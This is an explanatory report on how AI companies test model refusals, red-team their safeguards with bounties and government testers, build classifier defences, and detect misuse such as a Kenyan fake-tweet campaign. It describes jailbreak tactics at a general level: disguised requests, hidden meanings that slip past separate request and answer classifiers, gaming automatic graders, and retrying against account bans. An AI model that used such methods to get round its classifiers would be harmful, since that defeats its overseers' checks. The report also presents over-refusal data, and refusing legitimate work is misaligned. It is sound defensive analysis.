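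Tom Inglesby's complaint that no US policy requires companies to test for biological risks is more accurate about federal policy than about California's. Federal officials can examine some models before release, but only if the company agrees. Google says it is taking part in this voluntary process with Argon, according to Help Net Security.

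## Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests

To test refusals, which capability evaluations deliberately ignore, testers send a model requests it should decline and count how often it does. They also send legitimate requests on similar subjects, because a model that refused everything would pass the first part of the test but be useless.

### How a refusal test works

Testers write or collect requests that break the provider's usage policy, then add legitimate requests that resemble them. For example, a test might include both a request for software that secretly reads a partner's messages and a question about how to find such software on one's own phone. A person or another model then judges whether each answer was acceptable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which uses an internal set of single requests that violate xAI's policy, in several languages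 including English, Spanish and Chinese. A separate model judges whether Grok helped or refused.

The test measures the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely and the share of legitimate requests that it refused. A model can sometimes handle a harmful request safely without refusing it. For example, if someone asks for a fake email from a bank, the model could explain how to recognise one, and a grader might count that as safe.

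Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 legitimate ones. A program that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful requests and fails all the legitimate ones, and a program that helps with everything does the reverse. Real models fall between these extremes. For example, model A might refuse 990 of the harmful requests and 100 of the legitimate ones, while model B refuses 950 harmful requests and 5 legitimate ones.

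Whether Model A's lower rate of harmful answers justifies its extra refusals depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage they do. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, then a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones. Model A would answer 10 of these and refuse 99,900 legitimate requests. Model B would answer 50 and refuse 4,995. Choosing A therefore prevents 40 harmful answers but adds almost 95,000 refusals of legitimate requests, or about 2,400 for each harmful answer prevented. That might be justified if the harmful requests were for help with a biological weapon, but it would not be for phishing emails that criminals could write without AI.

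The calculation assumes that legitimate users' requests are similar to those in the test. They mostly aren't, because testers choose legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, where mistaken refusals are likely. A model that refuses 1% of such requests will refuse a much smaller share of ordinary ones.

### Three public tests from 2024

Jailbreak researchers used to write their own requests and grade the answers in their own way, which made their results hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this with *HarmBench*, a public set of 510 harmful behaviours and a model trained to grade the answers. They used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. None of the attacks worked against every model, but every model was vulnerable to at least one of them.

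*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) reports that many graders counted a jailbreak as successful if the model didn't refuse, even when its answer was vague or wrong. The paper's benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden requests and a stricter way of scoring. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer gets the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. An answer rated 0 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing would therefore score 0.25, while a simpler grader might count it as a complete success. Souly and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks that got past refusals made the model's answers worse.

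*AgentHarm*, by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), extended refusal testing to agents. It has 110 malicious tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories that include fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The agent gets simulated tools, such as an email program that doesn't send anything, and the grader checks which steps it carried out. The results therefore show whether an agent that agrees to commit fraud can also carry it out. Several leading models of the time complied with many of the tasks without a jailbreak.

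Good scores on these tests would now be weak evidence of safety. The requests have been public for about two years, so a developer could have trained a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI run their own private refusal tests.

### Near-perfect scores on single questions

Models now do very well on the simplest private tests. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model from October 2026, responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless ones, down from 3.05% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran this test with nearly the same system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) as its chat app uses, but without other protections such as live monitoring.

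Such scores make it hard to tell models apart. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an earlier model, already called Anthropic's test of harmful requests saturated when Opus 4.5 scored 99.78%. Its author thought the real test was now how often a model refuses harmless requests. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of them, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic reports that the larger Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5. The drop occurred mainly on requests about illegal substances. Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests.

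Even a perfect score has a margin of error. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes a test of 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections, based on patterns in real use. Haiku 5.5 handled every harmful request safely and refused one legitimate request (0.33%). Even with no failures in 300 harmful requests, a model's true failure rate on requests like these could still be as high as about 1%, which is significant if it gets many of them.

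Grading errors matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a model fails on 3 of 1,000 harmful requests and the grader wrongly marks 1% of the safe answers as harmful. The grader will report about 13 failures, about 10 of which are its own mistakes. A grader that marks harmful answers as safe could miss all three real failures. A difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two models may therefore come from the grader.

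### Conversations and ambiguous requests

Because a user can't build up a story in a single question, Anthropic also has a model play a user who tries to steer Claude towards something harmful over several messages. In the election version of this test, Anthropic found that all of Haiku 5.5's answers were acceptable in 99% of conversations through the API and 98% on claude.ai, compared with 93% and 87% for Haiku 4.5.

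In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, two of the areas in which Anthropic's investigators found people misusing Claude. An average over all subjects could hide these differences, because a gain in one area can cancel a loss in another.

Test results also depend on how people reach the model. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt than through the API without a system prompt. Haiku 5.5 got worse on weapons conversations in that API setting. Anthropic advises developers who use the API to add their own safeguards, but a malicious developer has no reason to do so. The result without a system prompt is more relevant to attacks made through a stolen API key.

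OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's older tests had become relatively saturated, so it built new ones, called Production Benchmarks, from difficult conversations like those it sees in real use. It chose cases that its existing models didn't yet handle well. Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety category. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings.

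OpenAI used another set of conversations to test whether Astra can recognise that someone may be planning violence or self-harm when no single message shows it. Astra did much better than earlier models. OpenAI tested the model alone and with "safety context", a system that combines warning signs from different conversations. Testing with safety context is closer to what a real user encounters, and testing the model alone shows what its own training contributes.

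### Why companies' scores can't be ranked

OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores between its older and newer system cards, because its policies, graders and requests have changed. Scores from different companies are even harder to compare. Anthropic's 99.71% covers a mixture of subjects and was measured with a chat app's system prompt. OpenAI's new benchmarks consist of cases chosen because its models had trouble with them, so a model with a lower score on those benchmarks could still be safer than one with a higher score on Anthropic's test.

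Google often reports a change instead of a rate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from August 2026, reports that the model's text safety result, where lower is better, rose by 1.17 percentage points compared with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google calls the two models similar overall. Whether that is fair depends on how often the older model broke the rules. An increase from 1% of test cases would more than double the rate, while the same increase from 30% would hardly matter.

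Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card, from February, has the same kind of table. It reports that unjustified refusals fell by 0.08 percentage points compared with Gemini 3 Pro, while safety got slightly better on some measures and slightly worse on others. All the results in these tables come from automated tests, without human graders or red-teaming.

Google's documentation for the more capable Gemini 4 Argon is much longer but has similar problems. Mowshowitz's summary is that the model card reports better numbers on safety, tone and refusals. He complains that he often couldn't tell what the scores in the accompanying 217-page report meant. He also accuses Google of changing which older model it compares Argon with so that Argon always wins.

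The report includes what Google calls coverage evaluations of its safeguards against misuse, but only for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not for fraud or surveillance. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Carbon, Argon's successor, uses safeguards built on Argon's. The published results the article describes are for cyber skills, reliability and resistance to hidden instructions.

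### When the model has tools

An agent can do harm, such as sending phishing emails, before it writes its final response, so OpenAI grades its actions as well as the response. OpenAI based its agentic tests on difficult real conversations, including some in which ChatGPT could act through connected services. It found that Astra was better than earlier models at recognising harm in these requests and avoiding harmful actions, such as helping someone commit fraud.

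Anthropic has published more detailed results. In one test, it gave its models 61 cyber-related requests that break its usage policy, such as writing malware, building software to monitor someone without consent, or flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline. It ran each request 10 times in Claude Code, which several of the attackers in Anthropic's reports used. In a second test, Anthropic gave the models control of a computer in a closed environment and asked them to do 112 harmful tasks, including collecting people's data without permission and spreading harmful content.

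| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

The newer models refuse far more than Haiku 4.5 did, but they still score much lower than they do on single questions. Haiku 5.5 failed on 0.29% of harmful requests in the chat test and didn't refuse 15.7% of those in Claude Code. Tool use can't explain the whole gap. The coding test is entirely about cybersecurity, where harmful and legitimate work look alike, while the chat test also covers subjects such as extremism and child safety. The model also had the benefit of claude.ai's system prompt in the chat test.

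The test has only 61 coding requests, each run ten times, so small differences between models mean little. Opus 5.5 refused about 494 of its 610 runs and Haiku 5.5 about 514. Two requests that Haiku always refused and Opus never did would produce that gap. Repeating a request shows how consistent a model is, but it doesn't add new kinds of harm. If the ten runs of a request usually end the same way, the margin of error for Opus 5.5's refusal rate is about ten percentage points.

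Consistency matters because attackers can try again. Opus 5.5's average refusal rate of 81.0% could mean that it has an independent 19% chance of helping on each attempt, in which case someone who sent a harmful request five times would get help at least once about 65% of the time. It could also mean that the model always helps with 19% of requests and always refuses the rest, in which case resending a refused request unchanged would achieve nothing.

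These rates also don't show how useful the help was. Help Net Security reports that in a separate test of multi-stage cyber operations, with safeguards switched off, an early version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of the challenges, Sonnet 5.5 46.1% and Opus 5.5 67.6%. An attacker would therefore probably gain much more when Opus fails to refuse than when Haiku does, although the two models refuse at similar rates.

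Anthropic also tests how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The test measures what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, so it doesn't show how often the released model would refuse.

### Refusing less or judging better

Security professionals need coding agents that will help them test a website or analyse malware, so Anthropic paired its 61 forbidden requests with 61 sensitive but permitted ones. Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9% of the permitted requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. It also refused more of the forbidden requests, so it must have got better at telling the two apart.

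In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5.5 helped with permitted security work more often than any other model, but it also refused malicious requests least often. It seems more likely to help with security work in general, whether permitted or malicious.

Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards in its products. With those safeguards, most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), so Opus 5.5 may never answer a customer who asks it for malware. The share of malicious requests that Anthropic stops in its products is therefore probably higher than the 81.0% measured in these tests.

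Extra safeguards can also make over-refusal worse than a test of the model alone shows, because a classifier may block legitimate requests that the model would rarely refuse. Anthropic says that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". If a classifier blocks a biologist's legitimate question before it reaches the model, that block doesn't count toward Anthropic's low over-refusal rate.

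A full test would send both kinds of request through the whole product and report the two rates together. Testing each layer separately is still useful because it shows which one failed, and because only the model's own refusals can stop an attacker who gets past the classifier.

### What the test requests leave out

Most test requests are openly harmful, which makes them easy to grade and easy to refuse. The procurement manager for a Moscow design bureau sent emails asking for quotes on magnetometers. Those emails would have been hard to fit into such a test, because a grader who saw only one of them would probably have labeled it legitimate.

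The table of contents of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists experimental tests with more difficult versions of both harmful and harmless requests, and a separate test with ambiguous ones. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security, says the harmful requests are disguised. A request for help with human trafficking, for example, might be presented as a logistics problem for a respectable-sounding charity. Such requests are closer to what attackers send, but a well-disguised one may not contain enough evidence for anyone to judge whether it is harmful. A model that refused it might also have to refuse real charities.

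Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer whom Anthropic calls GTG-30006, a little more than the current models refuse in the Claude Code test. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the versions of Claude and the requests were different, but the test doesn't seem wildly unrealistic for people who say what they want. The test is much less informative about the ordinary web-development tasks into which the developer then divided the work.

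A test could imitate this by giving a model a whole harmful project in pieces and grading what it had built by the end. Tests with simulated users who steer a conversation over several messages partly do this, but they can't reproduce a project spread over 16 organisations' accounts, because no single copy of the model receives enough of it.

A model could look safer than it is if it refuses a harmful request because the request looks like a test.

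### What providers have changed

Some companies now train models on both kinds of request used in the test, harmful and harmless. xAI first trains Grok on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, then uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on both kinds together. Rewarding only refusals would push the model towards refusing everything.

OpenAI has also made the line between allowed and refused requests depend on the user. It trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This lets OpenAI use information about a user that a single message can't show, without adding restrictions for everyone else. It doesn't address users OpenAI hasn't flagged, and an honest researcher flagged by mistake gets a less useful model.

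Anthropic relies more on limits that differ between models. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 allows more defensive security work than Sonnet 5.5 but blocks penetration testing. Looser limits make sense for a model that completes so few of the cyber challenges, but they also mean Anthropic has to set new limits for each model, since the next small one may be much better at breaking into systems.

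## Red-teaming the safeguards

Refusal tests usually work from a fixed list of requests. Red-teamers work more like determined attackers. When the model refuses, they change the request and try again, and they often have to get past classifiers and account checks as well.

Above all, red-teamers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden requests in an area. Someone who tricks a model into answering one question about a chemical weapon still has many questions left, and may need a new trick for each. With a universal jailbreak, that person in effect has a model without safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a beginner would need a universal jailbreak, because beginners need detailed answers at most steps of a project and can't tell when an answer is wrong.

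### Who attacks the safeguards, and on what terms

Companies use staff and other models to attack their own safeguards. OpenAI has attacker models write jailbreaks and trains its products to resist them. Before it released Astra, it reran the jailbreaks from previous rounds to make sure the earlier fixes still worked. An automated attacker can make far more attempts than a person, but a model trained against it may learn to resist only that attacker. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it had kept out of training.

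Government testers get access that no customer has. OpenAI gave the UK's AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of their guardrails, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. AISI's testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some safeguards and penalties so that the testers could test the rest separately. This access helps testers find flaws before attackers do, but it also means an outsider would probably need longer to find the same flaws.

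According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found universal jailbreaks, which led Anthropic to change the design. CAISI also found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

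These testers work from outside the companies. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could test each change to its safeguards, instead of getting a nearly finished version shortly before a release.

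Companies also run bug bounties for jailbreaks. The company sets the questions and decides what counts as a success.

Red-teamers publish much less than they find. OpenAI releases a summary of its safeguards report and withholds details that might help attackers, although it has shown its scenarios for biological attacks to selected outsiders. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests, and its trends report doesn't name the models whose safeguards it compares. Readers therefore tend to learn that a jailbreak exists and how long it took to find, but not how it works. This is sensible, since attackers could use a published jailbreak, but it means readers have to take the company's word that a fix worked.

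### From written rules to a classifier

Much of this testing concerns classifiers. Anthropic builds some of its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

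To turn the list of rules into training examples for the classifier, Anthropic uses a language model without the usual training to refuse. The model writes requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and rewords the examples or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The labels stay the same, so the classifier learns that a forbidden request in French is still forbidden. The researchers also add a large number of harmless requests from contractors.

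Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal. A classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block anything that mentions a chemical.

In Anthropic's original design, one classifier checked the request before the model answered, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off, even mid-sentence. A lower threshold stops more jailbreaks but also cuts off more legitimate answers, such as those to chemistry students' questions.

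When a new danger appears, the company can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without first collecting enough real requests from people trying to make weapons.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic tested a prototype safeguard through a bug bounty. It invited 405 people, 183 of whom actively participated, and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anyone who found a universal jailbreak could win up to $15,000. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, with a best estimate of 4,720 hours.

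None of the 113 reports that participants in the bounty submitted contained answers to all ten questions, even though Anthropic counted any answer with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. If it had required the same level of detail, no report would have had more than five acceptable answers. But the prototype classifier also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which few customers would tolerate. The bounty therefore showed that a classifier could withstand skilled attackers, but left open whether one could do so in a usable product.

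One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had caught the harmful answers. A mistake in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 more tokens after each warning. An attacker wouldn't care which part had failed, and a test of the classifier alone would have missed the mistake.

After an earlier, stricter version, Anthropic built a set of classifiers to guard against chemical weapons. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of a set of machine-written jailbreaks succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. The paper notes that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, as one would expect. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model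 by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its safeguards meant to block eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

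Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found. Both points are fair, but a real attacker may have much more than a week and has no reason to report a successful method.

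### Judging the question and answer together

Further testing revealed a weakness in the design, which checked the request and the answer separately. An attacker could use the request to give harmless words a hidden meaning, and the answer would then look innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange.

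The new classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old pair, so the researchers put one that needs less in front of it. This first classifier screens everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious. Fairly frequent false alarms are acceptable because each one only leads to a second check, which the user doesn't notice.

In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation that takes almost no extra compute because it uses signals the main model already produces while writing its answer. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combined both scores to decide whether to block the exchange. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the compute needed, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

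The researchers had red-teamers try to make each design answer eight forbidden questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the old design | Red-team attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
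| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly uses less computing power, but whether it is more secure is less certain than it appears from the table. If it had been as easy to break as the old one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and payments also changed between rounds.

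Anthropic says refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 study, which used a different set of rules and only 5,000 conversations. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' measurement of the old design, refusals fell by about a third. One refusal in 2,000 harmless requests is a minor inconvenience for most users, though biologists and chemists are probably refused more often than anyone else.

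Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. Such a result depends on who does the testing. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the previous design either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic measured the refusal rate of the final design on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's systems also use two stages, but the first only checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject such as biology. For Astra, OpenAI has also widened the scope of its monitoring for users it considers high-risk, to catch abuse spread over several conversations.

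### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested other companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, stated that its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards they had tested. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers that were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

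Jailbreaks became harder to find for some models. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes with an already public method. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new method. The UK government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

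Other models improved much less, so the figure describes only two models. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent models. Protection also varied by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies put their strongest classifiers on biology, which has fewer harmless uses to protect than a subject like computer security. People who use models for fraud or propaganda may never encounter such a safeguard.

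More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI concludes that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much work the company puts into it.

Tests in 2026 focused on cybersecurity. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). They developed it in about six hours, according to Digital Today.

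The next model, GPT-5.6, held up no better. According to OpenAI's system card, as cited by the security vendor Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as searching for vulnerabilities, and apparently didn't make the model worse at them. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

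OpenAI reports that in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI's attackers designed their prompts to defeat earlier models. It also measures only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers that would check the same requests in the product.

Astra also did better than its predecessors against automated attackers that read each answer and adjust their next message. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training, and they differed considerably from the ones used in training, so it is less likely that Astra did better simply by recognising familiar attacks.

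### What the measurements capture

The percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeed depends heavily on which attempts are tested. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, 86% of jailbreaks worked on Claude without classifiers, and in another, only about 14% did. For the first test, the researchers used machine-written jailbreaks and excluded any that failed even on a model with no training to refuse. For the second, they used a sample of the attempts people had submitted during the bounty. Many participants had disguised their questions so thoroughly that the answers were of little use, and even the model with no training to refuse gave an answer harmful enough to count only 16% of the time.

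Comparing defences within one test is more informative. In the bounty sample, adding a classifier for requests reduced the success rate from 14% to 2%, and adding one for answers reduced it to 0.5%.

The number of expert hours is a better measure of the effort an attack takes, but it may come from a single team's search, and a different team might have been luckier. It also measures the time to discover a jailbreak, not the time to use it. If the discoverer shares the method, the next person may need only the 10 minutes that AISI's expert spent on the earlier model.

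Testers also have to judge how good the answers are because, as Souly and colleagues found, some jailbreaks make them worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it got 74.2% right. When they applied two methods that disguise requests and answers, the scores fell to 32.3% and 49%, so someone using these methods to build a weapon would get much less reliable advice. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less, and the jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 reportedly made its answers hardly any worse.

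Graders can be easier to fool than safeguards. In the bounty, an automatic grader checked each answer against a list of points that an unguarded model would have covered. Some of the most successful participants got the model to write very long answers that happened to include enough of these points. Others asked a question so vague that it was barely harmful. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest. AISI warns that its measure of compliance doesn't show whether the information was correct or whether a beginner could use it.

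### Attackers who keep trying

Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The chance is just under 10% with ten attempts and about 95% with 300. Even the 4.4% success rate of Anthropic's first classifiers would give an attacker a 99% chance over 100 independent attempts.

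In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI gives an automated attacker several attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all of them. A model can therefore do very well on average and still fail when the attacker gets many attempts.

Bans reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. If a provider closes an account after ten failed attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding with that account. With ten accounts, the attacker gets 100 attempts and about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

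Bans are less predictable in practice. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure a 5% chance of a ban, the attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account (0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95)). Five such accounts would raise that to about 60%. Bans therefore achieve much less when a reseller replaces banned accounts for free, unless the provider can recognise that the new account belongs to the same person.

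Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the provider or the attacker. Resending a jailbreak that a classifier has recognised will probably fail again, but a skilled attacker learns from each failure and improves the next attempt. After a success, the attacker can reuse the method, and p rises from 1% to perhaps nearly 100% until the provider finds and fixes the weakness.

Defenders benefit when an attacker needs many answers. The most successful participant in Anthropic's bounty got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports. If an attacker needs detailed answers for all ten steps of a project and has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

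Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which they call illustrative, to argue that classifiers could greatly reduce uplift. They assume that all steps are equally hard and independent of each other. But in the bounty, more than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question and only four included an answer to the hardest. With a universal jailbreak, success on the ten steps is also not independent, because the same method works for nearly all of them. An attacker might also find a missing answer in a textbook or get it from another company's model.

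### Whether a breakable safeguard is worth having

Red-teaming may give people false reassurance, since AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. A company can truthfully announce that nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, and the public may conclude that none exists. When testers do find one, the company fixes that particular method, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and releases the model even though the testers expect to find more.

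OpenAI argues that no single layer of safeguards has to be perfect. It hypothesises that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so one harmful response matters less than whether refusals, blocks and bans together make the whole project too difficult. The attacker also has to avoid attention throughout, unlike an authorised red-teamer, who can fail thousands of times without consequences.

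This is a good argument about attackers with little skill or patience. AISI expects that a beginner would take far longer than its experts' seven hours to develop a similar jailbreak, and many beginners would presumably give up or switch to another model. The argument is less convincing about professionals such as GTG-10007, whose agents spent a month searching for software flaws. Such a group could easily spare six hours of expert work on a jailbreak, particularly if it then worked on long tasks without making the model worse.

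Red-teaming doesn't test the plausible claim that safeguards stop most attackers. Bounties measure what people can do when a company pays them to keep trying, not how many criminals give up after a few refusals. They also reveal little about detection, because providers often turn off bans for testers.

Red-teaming is more useful for finding weaknesses than for certifying that none remain. Attacks on Anthropic's first classifiers showed researchers that requests and answers had to be judged together, and the bounty exposed a software bug nobody was looking for. To compare models, companies would need to agree on how to rate the severity of a jailbreak. OpenAI says it is working with others in the industry on a common rating system.

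AISI argues that safeguards give defenders an "adaptation buffer", a period after they learn of a dangerous capability and before attackers can easily use it. For example, defenders could use this time to fix vulnerable software with the help of the same model. AISI doesn't claim that safeguards can prevent all misuse.

AISI cites estimates that models anyone can download are four to eight months behind the best commercial ones, and users can cheaply remove the refusals from a downloaded model. If that gap holds, even an unbreakable safeguard on a commercial model would keep a capability from attackers for less than a year.

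## Detecting and stopping misuse after release

Safeguards let some harmful requests through, so providers also search for misuse that has already happened. Anthropic's staff first detect suspicious activity, then investigate it, attribute it to someone if the evidence allows, disrupt it, and use the findings to strengthen the company's safeguards. They also share the findings with governments and other companies when relevant.

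### A case in Kenya

In one case, a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its platform led Anthropic to look for fake political campaigning in Kenya. Anthropic found a user who had Claude write tweets in batches of exactly 50. The user supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and told Claude to make the tweets look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election.

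The investigators found that the same user had used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. This suggested a marketing business that also did political work. They never learned who the user was. The tweets favoured the government, but Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved.

Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it, then built a detector for this method. The case was small, since the tweets hadn't spread beyond a network of fake accounts and local influencers.

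### The evidence at each stage

To detect misuse, a provider needs something that distinguishes an account from the rest. For example, a classifier may flag a message, or payment and network records may show that hundreds of new accounts use similar virtual cards and the same proxy.

Tips can come from people who see a part of the operation that the provider can't. WhatsApp told OpenAI about a group of scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. A messaging service can hear from scam victims, who never deal with the AI provider. OpenAI found records of workers' debts and fines and conversations about apparent detention and escape attempts, none of which the scam victims see.

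Investigators then need stored conversations and account records, partly to find other accounts run by the same people. Anthropic noticed that two of the three Chinese "stability maintenance" operations used the same exit point of a commercial VPN. This is weak evidence of a link by itself, because a VPN's customers share its servers, but it is more convincing when the accounts also do similar work in similar ways.

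Attribution often depends on what users reveal about themselves. Staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide where they were, but repeatedly told Claude their locations, employers and roles. Anthropic checked these details against public sources.

Other attributions are less certain. Anthropic has only "low confidence" that the person recruiting informants against Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. Attribution also affects how a provider can respond. If Anthropic can trace a pool of proxy accounts to one company, it can act against the company instead of banning the accounts one at a time.

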